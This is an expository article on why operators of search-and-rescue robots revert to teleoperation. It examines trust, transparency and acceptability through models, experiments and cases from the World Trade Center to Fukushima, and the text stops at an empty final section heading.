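# Why operators of search-and-rescue robots take back manual control: trust, acceptability and transparency

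## Rescue robots, levels of control and the meaning of trust

Emergency services send search-and-rescue robots into places too dangerous or cramped for people, such as collapsed buildings, smoke-filled road tunnels and damaged chemical plants. Their first documented use in a disaster was at Chernobyl in 1986, where they measured radiation and helped with the clean-up, according to *Athena* (2026), a design paper for a new tracked robot. Rescuers used them again at the World Trade Center in 2001 and at Fukushima in 2011. An operator usually controls the robot from a distance and sees the site through its cameras.

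Some of these robots can do part of the work alone, such as driving to a point on a map, but operators frequently steer by hand instead. Engineers, psychologists and rescuers have offered several explanations: operators distrust the robot, its behaviour surprises them, they fear legal blame for an accident, stress makes them return to what they know, or the autonomy is not good enough. The remedy depends on the explanation. A clearer display may correct a misunderstanding, but it will not help a robot cross rubble.

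### Robots and people at a disaster site

Schneider and Wildermuth's review, *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, found that most professional ground robots in rescue work come from bomb disposal. They are slow, battery-powered tracked vehicles with an arm, and operators need a lot of training to drive them up a staircase. The robot in *Athena* has a similar shape, with four separately movable flippers that help it over obstacles. Drones are mostly small craft with four or six rotors. They give commanders a view from above and sometimes a three-dimensional laser map, but their batteries limit them to short flights.

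Drones and ground robots both look for victims, measure chemical or radiological hazards and check whether damaged structures are safe to enter. Drones became the standard tool after about 2005, but ground robots are still used for jobs that need an arm or a street-level view. In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) point out that aerial images lack the details searchers use to recognise a missing person, such as face or gait.

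A rescue robot is operated by a small team. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* (Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, 2012) describes the team in NIFTi, a European research project with firefighters from Dortmund and Italy. The mission commander and the operator of the ground robot sat at a command post outside the danger zone. The drone pilot stood in the field and communicated with the post through the commander, using a hand-held radio. Some exercises added a specialist who watched the drone's video, and safety staff who kept the robots in sight. The commander and the ground-robot operator produced most of the radio traffic, so the operator had to drive, look and talk more or less at once.

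### One car in a tunnel, at four levels of control

In NIFTi's test case, which illustrates the levels of control, a lorry has lost its load in a tunnel and several cars have crashed. Barrels on the road may hold something hazardous, and nobody is allowed in until the commander knows where the smoke is coming from. Someone has to find out whether there are people in the cars.

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of its job it decides and does without human input. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) distinguish four levels in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offered its operator these levels in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects.

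Under teleoperation, the operator controls each of the robot's movements. *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit* (Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues) describes the NIFTi operator's screen, which shows camera video, a map that grows as the robot moves, and the robot's current plan. The operator watches the video for pallets and pipes, judges whether a gap is wide enough, steers through it, stops beside the car, turns the camera to the window and looks for a face. With spoken commands for small movements, such as "move forward", the operator doesn't need the joystick but still makes nearly all the same decisions.

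In waypoint navigation, the operator clicks on a spot beside the car, and the software plans a path and drives the robot there. Drone pilots commonly work this way. The operator watches the progress on the map and still decides where the robot should stop and what the picture shows. NIFTi's designers tried to hand over part of the decision about where to stop, so that an operator could say "go to the car". *Designing Intelligent Robots for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, by Kruijff, Colas and colleagues, explains how the software looks up where the windows sit on that model of car. It combines this with the camera's field of view and best distance, then marks on the map the positions from which a human face would appear large enough for face-detection software to work. Firefighters choose similar spots. When three operators drove by hand, they spent between 65 and 98 per cent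 of their observation time in areas of this kind, around cars or hazards. The designers therefore expected operators to find the robot's choice of position easy to understand.

In directed autonomy, several robots explore without a single destination, and software uses a kind of auction to assign each open task to the robot best placed to do it. The operator may mark the stretch of tunnel with the cars as a priority, or give one robot a particular task. The screen shows a shared map and a list of possible finds, each with an image and a location, and the operator decides which are real. Caltieri and Amigoni (2013), in *High-Level Commands in Human-Robot Interaction for Search and Rescue*, tested a related idea, with commands such as "explore in this area". Users covered more ground and found more victims, but their workload also rose, so more autonomy does not always make the job easier.

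Under full autonomy, the operator launches the robots but does not steer them. A robot inspects the car when the exploration software happens to send it there. In the experiments of Robinson and colleagues, full autonomy covered only the driving. The operator still had to confirm whether each find was a person, because the detectors raised many false alarms, and safety staff walked behind the robots with an emergency stop.

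Many systems let control pass between these levels during a mission, a design that *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) calls variable autonomy.

Fielded ground robots still do very little without an operator. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) report a wide gap in assistance functions between commercial robots and research platforms, and the robot they sent into a burnt-out German chemical plant ran by teleoperation alone. Zhou and colleagues add that fleets of ground robots are not yet widely used in urban search. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) states that people remain crucial for placing robots, guiding them over bad terrain and interpreting what they record.

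### What driving by hand costs

The main drawback of teleoperation is the attention it takes. In January 2011, three Dortmund firefighters each had up to 15 minutes to explore a mock tunnel accident with a NIFTi robot. Larochelle and colleagues worked out that steering and looking for a way through took 8 to 10 minutes of a run, which left 2 to 5 minutes for studying the scene. The operators found all three cars but only one or two of the five dummies that stood in for victims. Driving does not fully explain this poor result, because the cameras sat 50 centimetres above the ground, a bad height for looking into cars, and technical faults cut two of the runs short. With three operators, the figures can only illustrate the problem, but they are consistent with the operators' own ratings, which seemed to show a higher cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands) when they had spent more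 time navigating.

A second problem is that the cameras' narrow view gives operators too little situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues studied 12 teleoperated runs by the three best teams at a 2003 rescue-robot competition in Padua. They counted 52 incidents in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the surroundings, and traced every one to the operator's poor grasp of where the robot was, what state it was in or what stood next to it.

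Every incident fell into the same category, but the study's other categories, such as misunderstandings between people or between robots, hardly applied to teams with one operator and no autonomy. About half of the incidents involved obstacles. Operators could often tell that a robot was stuck only from the picture no longer changing or the motors racing, and they could not see what held it. The team whose operator could tilt a camera down to see the robot's wheels got through very tight gaps.

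The radio link is another problem. Teleoperation needs a continuous connection with little delay, because an operator watching delayed video reacts too late. Schneider and Wildermuth note that buildings, metal structures and high radiation all interfere with radio, and that a cable, the usual substitute, snags on debris or on the robot itself. At the German chemical plant, the fire brigade planned to fly a drone indoors to give the ground robot's operators a second view, but abandoned the flight because the signal did not penetrate the building well enough.

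Part of the appeal of manual control is mundane. Teleoperation requires little of the robot. In the Dortmund trial the path-planning software worked poorly in the clutter, so the firefighters had to drive. They also coped better than the researchers had feared. The maps they sketched during the runs mostly placed objects within a metre of their true positions. Kruijff and colleagues report that the firefighters called the dim, low-resolution video good enough, even when it refreshed too slowly for safe driving.

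Manual control is also a fallback. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024) describes a study with operators who use robots to help dismantle illegal drug laboratories. The operators valued adjustable autonomy partly because they could take control when something went wrong. They were more comfortable with a robot that was mainly steered by hand and acted by itself second, because the reverse was a big step from their present practice. This preference may reflect caution, habit or an accurate memory of failures, and we cannot tell which from the operators' stated comfort alone.

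### Trust, and how it differs from use

Researchers in this field usually take their definition of trust from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. An operator who clicks on a point behind the smoke without seeing the route trusts the robot in this sense, since after a mistake the team could lose the robot and the minutes that a victim needs.

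Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to reliance. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A person may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Taking back manual control is therefore weak evidence of distrust, and researchers who want to show distrust have to measure the attitude separately.

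Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. An operator with calibrated trust lets the robot drive itself along the clear roadway and takes over at the pallets, where the planner is known to fail. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's abilities, and it can lead to disuse, which means leaving automation unused where it would have helped. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Taking over from a robot that cannot pass the pallets is not disuse. Identifying disuse requires knowing how the robot would have performed without the takeover, which mission logs seldom record.

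An operator can also trust one of the robot's functions and not another. For example, an operator may rely on the robot's map but never on its path planner, and a single questionnaire item on "trust in the robot" would not distinguish between the two.

Transparency is how clearly a robot shows what it is doing, why, what it will do next and what it cannot do. For example, a transparent rover that stops in front of a gap displays that the gap is too narrow for its tracks, so the operator does not have to guess why it stopped. Kruijff and colleagues argue that operators who do not know what to expect of a robot go back to teleoperation, however capable the robot is. Acceptability is how willing operators and their organisations are to let a robot use its autonomous abilities. A fire service might accept drones flying themselves between waypoints above a site, but insist on manual driving near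 casualties.

### Taking over and never letting go

Acceptability covers both operators and organisations, so the term can hide differences between their decisions. One is reversion, in which an operator who has been using a more autonomous mode switches back to teleoperation or small movement commands during a mission. Laursen, in *Robot to Human*, describes firefighters at Montelibretti, near Rome, who mostly took manual control once their robot was a few metres inside a smoke-filled tunnel.

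An organisation that refuses autonomy does so when it buys equipment, months before a mission, so its operators never face the choice. Stress in a tunnel may explain why an operator takes back manual control, but it cannot explain that purchasing decision. Nosengo (2019), in *The future of rescue robotics*, summarises interviews with seven rescue experts from five countries, who said adoption depended mainly on robustness and ease of use. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) likewise identifies reliability as the main barrier to wide use, and Zhou and colleagues add legal responsibilities and the need for plans that an agency can explain and audit.

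Some manual missions fit neither description. The researchers at the chemical plant had built a module with sensors and assistance software for their robot, and they write that waypoint navigation would have been particularly useful because they already knew where the damaged reactor was. They removed the module because it needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up in time across a safety distance of some 200 metres, and because its housing would not withstand the corrosive air. Driving the robot to the valve manually took about ten minutes. Classifying missions by control mode alone would group this one with those in which an operator had stopped trusting the robot.

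## Theories of why an operator keeps or takes back control

A mission log records when an operator took over, but not why. Psychologists and roboticists have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about when operators will take over and whether a better display would change that.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

An influential theory comes from industrial process control, where people supervise automatic controllers. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) analysed how operators changed their strategy after faults. They proposed that operators choose manual control when their confidence in their own control exceeds their trust in the automatic controller, and automatic control when the reverse is true. Under this theory, a rescuer who moderately trusts a robot's path planner will still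 drive by hand if she is more confident in her own driving.

The fuller model adds inertia, which favours the mode already in use, and a bias towards manual control when trust and self-confidence are about equal. In an invented example, an operator rates her trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. Because of her bias, trust must exceed self-confidence by 15 points before she prefers autonomy, and inertia shifts this threshold by 10 points in favour of her current mode. She therefore lets the robot keep driving itself while trust leads by more than 5 points, but once she is driving by hand, she hands back control only when trust leads by more than 25. With a lead of 10 points she would stay in whichever mode she was already using, so a brief failure can cause a takeover that lasts much longer than the failure.

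The model predicts that two operators who trust a robot equally may still make different choices about taking control. Training that makes people better drivers could lead them to take over more often. A display that raises an operator's trust in the robot may not change that choice if the operator's self-confidence still exceeds that trust.

The evidence that operators decide by comparing their trust in the automation with their self-confidence is mixed. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe an experiment in which the difference between the two was the only predictor of whether participants relied on the automation. Faults in the automation lowered participants' trust but not their self-confidence. Research with a higher level of automation did not reproduce the result. There, trust depended on properties of the system, such as false diagnoses,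 while self-confidence depended on the operator's history, such as having been responsible for an accident. Rescue robots range from simple steering aids to software that chooses its own tasks, so the comparison may predict reliance in only some of their modes.

Trust also takes time to fall and to recover. Lewis and colleagues report that in one of Lee and Moray's experiments, continual faults brought trust to its lowest point only after six trials, and trust then gradually recovered even though the faults continued. After a loss of trust, people take longer to switch the automation back on when the risk is high, so a rescue mission may end before the operator does so.

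Parasuraman and Riley add that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation. They consider any one person's choice difficult to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much. Some critics call trust in automation a "folk model" that no observation could refute. That criticism is fair when a researcher infers distrust from a takeover and then uses that distrust to explain the takeover. Lee and Moray's model avoids this problem only if researchers measure trust and self-confidence separately from the operator's choice between manual and automatic control.

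### Experience, reputation and predictability

The comparison with self-confidence does not explain why a rescuer would start with little trust in a robot. Stormont and Allan, in *Managing Risk in Disaster Scenarios with Autonomous Robots*, take their answer from research on software agents, where trust comes from confidence, based on a person's own past dealings with an agent, and reputation, based on what others report about it.

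Firefighters who have trained together have watched each other work and heard about each other from past colleagues. Few rescuers have spent as much time with a robot, and an autonomous robot is harder to learn about. A small change in its map can make it choose a different route from the same starting point, so the operator cannot tell which past runs will help predict the next one. On this view, unpredictable behaviour lowers trust even in a robot that seldom fails.

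Lewis and colleagues report that, in experiments with other kinds of automation, faults of varying size reduced trust more than large constant faults did, and that faults do not necessarily reduce trust when people know about them beforehand. They suggest that predictability may matter at least as much as reliability. A planner that always stops at pallets might then be easier to work with than one that crosses them two times out of three. If so, joint training should increase trust even when the robot's software stays the same.

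A robot's reputation can also affect people who have never used one, including those who decide what a fire service buys. After teleoperated robots failed at the La Conchita mudslides and in the Crandall Canyon mine, Stormont and Allan concluded that even robots without autonomy were not reliable enough for rescuers to trust. They describe a cycle in which rescuers do not trust unreliable robots and therefore do not use them. Rescuers then have no chance to gain confidence in a better robot or recommend it to others.

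Stormont and Allan explored how trust and reliability interact by simulating a grass fire in NetLogo, a programming language for models made up of many simple agents. Equal numbers of human and robot firefighters, 50 of each by default, start at random positions on uniform grassland. Both groups move and put out fires equally well, and at least one new fire starts at every step. The humans all share one trust value, which starts at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and they call on the robots only when it reaches 75. The user can also set both groups' starting reputations and the robots' reliability, which ranges from 0 (they always fail) to 100 (they never fail) and is 50 by default.

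In a typical run, the humans work alone until they can no longer keep up with the fires, then call the robots. They stop asking for help once the fires are under control again. Near the end, they call the robots one last time for fires they cannot reach themselves.

This result follows from the program's rules, so it is not a discovery about trust under pressure. In the program, workload is the main influence on trust, so trust rises as the humans have more fires to put out, and when it reaches 75 they call the robots. Stormont and Allan conclude from the predictability of the results that the model needs more factors and more realism. They do not report how the outcome varies with the robots' reliability, and they had not yet built a version with humans alone, which would show how much the robots helped.

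The simulation's rule linking workload to trust is also doubtful. A firefighter who calls a robot because nobody else is free may distrust it as much as before. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and in this case only her reliance has changed. The rule also conflicts with the idea that stress makes operators return to manual control, because overload in the simulation always increases the use of robots.

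### Transparency and changing expectations

Kruijff and colleagues trace an operator's decision to keep or take back control to what the operator can see of the robot's behaviour. In their account, operators need transparency to understand and trust the robot, and they need that trust to delegate work to it.

This theory predicts that if two robots drive equally well, operators will delegate more to the one with the clearer display. Kruijff and colleagues suggest that showing why the robot cannot do something may matter even more than showing what it is doing and plans to do. An operator who knows the reason can choose another route. If the robot stops without explanation, the operator does not know whether the planner, the radio or a motor is at fault, or whether the next waypoint will fail too.

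Kruijff and colleagues describe the problem as an expectation gap, the difference between what a user expects of a robot and what it does. Studies of human-robot interaction typically compare people's expectations before and after they use a robot. Kruijff and colleagues argue that rescue work requires managing expectations online, meaning continuously during the mission, because expectations change as situations and plans do. For example, a robot may cross a clear stretch of road so smoothly that its operator expects the same speed among wrecked cars. The robot would have to correct that expectation when it reached the cars, before the operator concluded that something had broken.

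A companion paper, *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012), describes the retreat to manual control as a matter of degree. When something was unclear, operators in the team's 2011 tunnel trial went from waypoints to small movement commands, or all the way to teleoperation. Kruijff also separates several things an operator may trust or distrust, including the hardware and network, the robot's decisions when information is incomplete, and the whole team's ability to get the job done. An operator who doubts the radio link needs different information from one who doubts the path planner.

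Kruijff proposes to remedy this by explicitly defining the robot's role in the team. The definition would set lower and upper limits on the robot's autonomy, state the conditions under which it can do its work, and name the people it should alert when it fails. When uncertain, the robot would ask the operator for help. The paper outlines this structure but does not provide a working model.

The evidence that transparency indirectly leads operators to delegate is weaker than the wording of the theory suggests. Kruijff attributes the operators' frustration partly to technical failures, and Kruijff and colleagues accept that slow or failing navigation could also explain why operators took control in the tunnel. They hoped to compare the effects of technical failure and transparency in later experiments using the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does part of the robot's work.

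Greater transparency could also reduce delegation. If a display accurately shows how often the planner gets stuck, an operator who trusted the planner too much should start to trust it less and drive by hand more often.

### Robots that fall short of their intended autonomy

In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) trace the difficulty to developers' assumptions. Kruijff and colleagues quote their "(Robin) Murphy's Law", named after a leading researcher in rescue robotics: "any deployment of robotic systems will fall short of the target level of autonomy". According to the law, this shortfall creates or worsens a shortfall in the means for robots to coordinate with the people responsible for the problem.

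The second shortfall matters because developers who expect a robot to drive itself have little reason to design a good station for driving it by hand. When the robot gets stuck in rubble, the operator must take over using controls and camera views meant for supervision. Woods and colleagues argue that developers underestimate the need for coordination with human team members. They describe automated agents as brittle, literal-minded and much less able than people to coordinate with a partner.

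If operators take over because the robot can't handle conditions its developers didn't anticipate, takeovers should cluster where a site has those conditions, whether or not the operator trusts the robot. For example, any operator would have to steer the robot past pallets it couldn't get around on its own. A clear warning could make the change of control quicker and safer, but the operator would still have to take over.

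The law is more useful as planning advice than as a theory. Developers choose the target, so a robot might meet it if they set it low enough. The law also cannot be used to predict how large the shortfall will be or which functions it will affect. It is still a reason for a rescue team to prepare for manual driving even when the robot is supposed to drive itself.

### One choice with several possible causes

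An invented example shows how different mechanisms can lead to the same decision. An operator has to get a robot to a car behind some pallets and wants to minimize the average time. The expected time is the driving time plus the chance of failure multiplied by the recovery time.

Teleoperation takes 4 minutes, with a 15 per cent chance of a 10-minute recovery. Autonomy takes 2 minutes and fails 20 per cent of the time. If recovery from an autonomous failure also takes 10 minutes, the operator should let the robot drive. The table shows this case and three variants, each with one change.

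| Case | Calculation | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 4 + 0.15 × 10 | 5.5 |
| Autonomy, 10-minute recovery | 2 + 0.20 × 10 | 4.0 |
| Autonomy, unexplained failure with 20-minute recovery | 2 + 0.20 × 20 | 6.0 |
| Autonomy, operator believes it fails 40 per cent of the time | 2 + 0.40 × 10 | 6.0 |
| Autonomy, blame for each failure counts as 8 extra minutes | 2 + 0.20 × (10 + 8) | 5.6 |

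Each of the three changes makes manual control the better choice. Recovery from an unexplained failure takes longer because the operator first has to find out what went wrong. A display that showed the cause of the failure would bring the figure back to 4.0, even if the operator's trust stayed the same. Transparency can therefore reduce takeovers by saving time as well as by building trust.

An operator may drive manually because they believe that the robot fails 40 per cent of the time. If it actually fails 20 per cent of the time, manual driving wastes an average of 1.5 minutes and is a case of disuse, which a record of the robot's past runs might correct. If the operator's estimate is accurate, manual driving is the better choice unless the robot's planner improves.

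An operator may weigh blame as if it were lost time. In this example, blame favours manual control because the operator expects it only for the robot's failures. If the operator expected the same blame for a mistake made while driving by hand, teleoperation would rise to 6.7 minutes and autonomy would again be better, at 5.6. Fear of blame therefore explains manual driving only if operators expect to be blamed more for a robot's mistake than for their own.

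Smaller changes can add up to the same result. If the operator believes that autonomy fails 30 per cent of the time, its average time is 5.0 minutes. If recovery takes 12 minutes and the failure rate stays at its original value, the average is 4.4 minutes. The operator would still choose autonomy in either case, but both changes together raise the average to 5.6 minutes, and the operator would drive by hand. A takeover alone does not show which of these considerations led to it. The calculation also compares only average times, and an operator who cannot risk losing 20 minutes while a victim waits may reject autonomy even when it is faster on average.

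### When manual control is the sound choice

*Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) examined a case in which people did not use an autopilot as its designers intended, and may have been right not to. Explanations based on distrust or poor transparency, by contrast, can suggest that avoiding autonomy is a mistake.

The participants piloted a simulated scout helicopter over partly forested country in 30-minute missions. They also typed commands to four other helicopters, which distracted them from flying. They used the autopilot by placing a waypoint on a map and pressing a button, much as an operator does in a rescue robot's waypoint mode. The experimenters expected people working alone to switch on the autopilot before typing and to fly by hand the rest of the time.

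None of the five one-person crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one hardly ever used it. The other two switched between modes but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

The autopilot worked as intended but was of little use for this purpose. Its top speed was 75 per cent of the manual maximum, and it used more fuel. Setting a waypoint took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds, and some commands were too urgent to delay. The helicopter was stable enough to coast to a halt at constant altitude if nobody was flying it, so it was safe to leave alone for a few seconds.

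Kirlik tested this reasoning with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices in changing conditions. The model has four states, which combine manual or automatic control with the presence or absence of a typing task. In each state the pilot can choose either control mode, and each state earns a reward for the time spent in it. The best policy is the set of choices with the highest average reward over the long run. It depends on how long the autopilot takes to switch on and off, how well it flies compared with the pilot, how often typing tasks arise, how long they last and the penalty for a delay. The results suggested that many of the participants may have been acting appropriately.

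The study does not show that the participants worked this out, and Kirlik could not establish why two of the crews switched modes when they did. The participants were young adults from a university, not professional pilots or rescuers. But the study does show that people can have good reason to leave a working aid unused. The same could be true of autonomy in a rescue robot that has to stop every few metres so its operator can look into a car. In the invented example above, autonomy would lose its advantage if setting the waypoints took more than 90 seconds.

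*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. A low rating may therefore be an accurate assessment of a poor robot rather than unwarranted distrust. To tell which it is, researchers have to compare the rating with the robot's actual performance.

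### Keeping trust sufficient during a mission

Much research on human-robot teams studies how to repair trust after a robot makes a mistake. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, instead propose keeping trust at a sufficient level throughout the mission. They call this trust satisficing, from the term for settling for something good enough.

How much trust is sufficient depends on the task. An operator may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not enough to let it move among injured people. The operator's trust in the robot is the same in both cases, but the second task requires more. Webb and Hunt would either raise trust or lower the amount the task requires, for example by giving the operator more control. Taking over is then a normal way to match control to the situation, and need not mean that the team has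 failed.

Before the mission, the team would answer a short survey about its trust in the robots and learn how they make decisions and where they are likely to fail. It would also agree on when control should pass between operator and robot. For example, an unreliable drone flying near civilians would have to switch to a lower level of autonomy. Emergency teams that meet an unfamiliar robot at the site would have little time for this preparation, so Webb and Hunt suggest that each field standardise its rules.

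During the mission, software would estimate trust from people's behaviour, because questionnaires would interrupt the work. One possible measure comes from an earlier experiment by Webb, Hunt and others, in which 22 participants each worked with two mobile robots in a test area of about 200 square metres. Changes in trust, measured by questionnaires before and after the task, correlated with how closely participants' movements matched those of the robot they used most. After the experimenters interrupted communication with the robots, one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." With so few participants, the correlation is only a reason to study the measure further. It also does not show whether trust causes people and robots to move in step or moving in step causes trust.

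Webb and Hunt also treat more frequent manual overrides as a possible sign of falling trust, which could prompt the robot to try to repair that trust. Kirlik's results show why this is risky. An operator may override the robot because its planner cannot get past the pallets, and an apology or promise would then only be a distraction. The software would first need to check whether the robot had performed well enough to deserve trust.

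## What happened at real disasters

To use a disaster as evidence about trust, we need to know what the robot could do by itself, because an operator can only refuse autonomy that the robot has. We also need to know who decided to drive it by hand and what reason they gave. Few disaster reports contain all of this.

### New York, La Conchita and Crandall Canyon

After the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001, rescuers sent robots beneath the rubble and into voids that people and dogs could not enter. One model was the Talon, a tracked military robot, according to *運用実績の収集・アーカイブ化*, in which Japan's economy ministry (METI) documents the robots that later worked at Fukushima. An operator steers the Talon with a joystick or a video-game controller. METI lists optional sensors, arms and radios for it, but no autonomous navigation.

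*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* describes the operators in New York as exhausted and short of sleep. They could see little in the dust and poor light, and they made mistakes. Stress is one of the proposed reasons for taking back manual control, but nothing in this account suggests that these operators had another mode to switch from. Their mistakes are better evidence that fatigue makes teleoperation more error-prone.

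On 10 January 2005, a mudslide buried 15 houses in La Conchita, a coastal community north of Los Angeles. Two days later a team from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, an American university group, arrived with two robots designed for this work. Stormont and Allan, relying on reports by the team's leader, Robin Murphy, write that the robots had no autonomy and that an operator controlled them through a cable.

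The team first put a small robot into a crushed part of a house, where someone had noticed an odour. It lost a track on a lump of clay while the operator could still see it, and the team pulled it back by its cable. The second attempt was a demonstration in a house that rescuers had already searched. The team put the robot in through a window for realism, but its tracks caught in a shag carpet and one came off. The rescuers who watched had good reason to distrust the tracks, and they concluded that the robots were not reliable enough to be useful.

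In 2007 the same group went to the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah, where a collapse had trapped miners. Rescuers had drilled a hole about 15 centimetres wide into a cavity where they hoped to find survivors. The team lowered a robot on a cable to the bottom and looked around, but the robot could not explore the cavity because the coal slurry there was almost liquid. The hole collapsed while the team was pulling the robot out, and they had to abandon the robot. Murphy's team expected to lose robots sometimes and was more disappointed by how little this one had searched than by its loss.

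Nobody at La Conchita or Crandall Canyon took control back from an autonomous robot. The failures there may have made rescuers warier of later robots, as Stormont and Allan argue, but they do not explain why an operator would leave a working autonomous mode unused.

### Driving robots through the Fukushima plant

Later papers cite Fukushima more directly than any other disaster as an example of distrust. In March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and radiation kept people out of much of the reactor buildings. The American company iRobot donated two PackBots, which are small tracked robots for bomb disposal, and two larger Warriors. The plant's owner, TEPCO, first sent PackBots into the reactor buildings in mid-April.

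One of the lead operators, a contractor's employee who signed himself S.H., blogged about the work almost daily. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* contains translated extracts from April to July 2011. S.H. drove with a game controller and watched the robot's cameras on a laptop. He had to keep switching the controller between driving and moving the arm, sometimes halfway up a staircase. Operators wore full-face masks and as many as five pairs of gloves. The robot's compass display went wrong indoors, but S.H. found its tilt display "immensely helpful".

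The operators improvised much of the driving. In the Unit 3 building, S.H. pushed rubble aside with the robot's arm and body to make a path. On 3 June, in Unit 1, the tracks slipped on a dusty slope on the way out. The operators took run-ups, searched for patches with more grip and raised the robot on its flippers to clear scrap from underneath. A route planner designed for passable floors would have failed here, and any operator would have had to take over, even one who trusted the planner.

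S.H. was also confident in his driving. He wrote that very few people in the world could operate robots so nimbly, and that he and his colleagues knew the buildings almost down to the individual pipe. In Lee and Moray's model, such self-confidence favours manual control. But the model describes a choice between manual and automatic control, and S.H. never mentions an autonomous mode in the translated posts.

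The drivers did not plan the missions alone either. According to the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers (日本機械学会), the team at the plant rehearsed a radiation survey in the less damaged Unit 5 and met just before the mission to confirm the plan and everyone's role. During the mission, a commander gave instructions, an operator steered, and others kept records, filmed, carried equipment and passed on messages. They worked where radiation was low enough, either in a room in a neighbouring building or in a vehicle parked tens of metres away. This procedure would have left a driver little freedom to change how the robot was controlled. However, the Society's description includes no rule against autonomy, so plant rules are only a possible explanation.

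### Did distrust rule out autonomy?

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy* gives three reasons why people still drive disaster robots by hand: the sites are unstructured and keep changing, the work needs human judgement, and high-risk industries are conservative and do not trust autonomous systems. Its example of the third reason is Fukushima, where it attributes "pure teleoperation" to a lack of trust, even though the robots had "various autonomous capabilities". It does not specify which robots had these capabilities, what they were or who distrusted them. It cites a 2013 paper by Nagatani, Koyanagi and other members of the team behind Quince, a Japanese rescue robot that reached the plant in June 2011.

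The claim is about an industry, so if it is correct, it explains why a plant owner would not allow autonomy, but not why a driver would take over during a mission.

Some machines at Fukushima did have automatic functions. According to METI, the T-Hawk, a small American drone, used satellite positioning to hover precisely over a target while taking pictures. TEPCO flew it over the reactors on several days in April 2011. Toshiba's four-legged robot, which inspected pipes under Unit 2 in December 2012, used software to control its steps on stairs and uneven ground. maxon, which supplies Quince's motors, says the operator chooses Quince's direction and the robot calculates the best flipper positions for the surface. The Quince team altered the robot heavily for Fukushima, and it is uncertain whether this function was used there.

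TEPCO therefore did not reject automation altogether. These functions help a machine hover, walk or climb, but they do not choose its route. They are much more limited than waypoint navigation, which a distrustful operator might have refused.

Koyanagi (2012), in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*, an article on putting disaster robots to practical use, reports tests that Quince's developers ran inside a reactor building. The thick concrete that shields the reactor also blocks radio, so the team concluded that wireless teleoperation was impossible and equipped Quince with a communication cable. The PackBots did work by radio inside the buildings, but S.H. and his colleagues often used one robot as a relay for the other. S.H. considered the radio unreliable and wrote that the officials in charge wanted the team to use cables on the stairs.

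Poor radio explains why the robots had a cable, but not why operators drove them manually. If anything, it favours autonomy, because a robot that can find its own way needs the operator less. According to the Society's description, operators paid special attention to signal strength and to the cable because a robot that lost contact could not come back. The robots evidently could not be relied on to drive themselves out of the building, which explains teleoperation more simply than distrust does.

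Radiation also limited what the team could add. Koyanagi notes that only shielding reduces the dose a robot receives at a given spot, but its weight makes a small robot less mobile. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported in 2012 that the team replaced Quince's movable camera with a fixed one and tested its electrical components with gamma rays. The hardware had to be reliable because nobody could repair the robot in a high-radiation area and novice operators might damage it. Navigation sensors and computers would also have needed protection, though Koyanagi does not give this as a reason for leaving autonomy out.

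The accident also exposed organisational problems. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* lists organisation and the scheme of operation among its main lessons. S.H. complained in May that the prefecture had suddenly stopped the robot missions. In June, TEPCO's own employees drove Quince, and he helped as a navigator because he knew the site. When they had trouble using it to install a water gauge, he noted that another company's workers had already installed one by hand, faster and with little exposure. He suspected that the robot was there partly to "perform" for television. This is one irritated worker's opinion, but it does not suggest that TEPCO was reluctant to use robots.

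Distrust of autonomy may still have played a part at Fukushima. Developers could have left out a navigation function because they knew TEPCO would not accept it, and a mission log would not show that. But the claim in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy* needs evidence that such a function was available and that someone turned it down. The accounts by S.H., METI and the Society contain no evidence of either.

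### The robot that lost its cable

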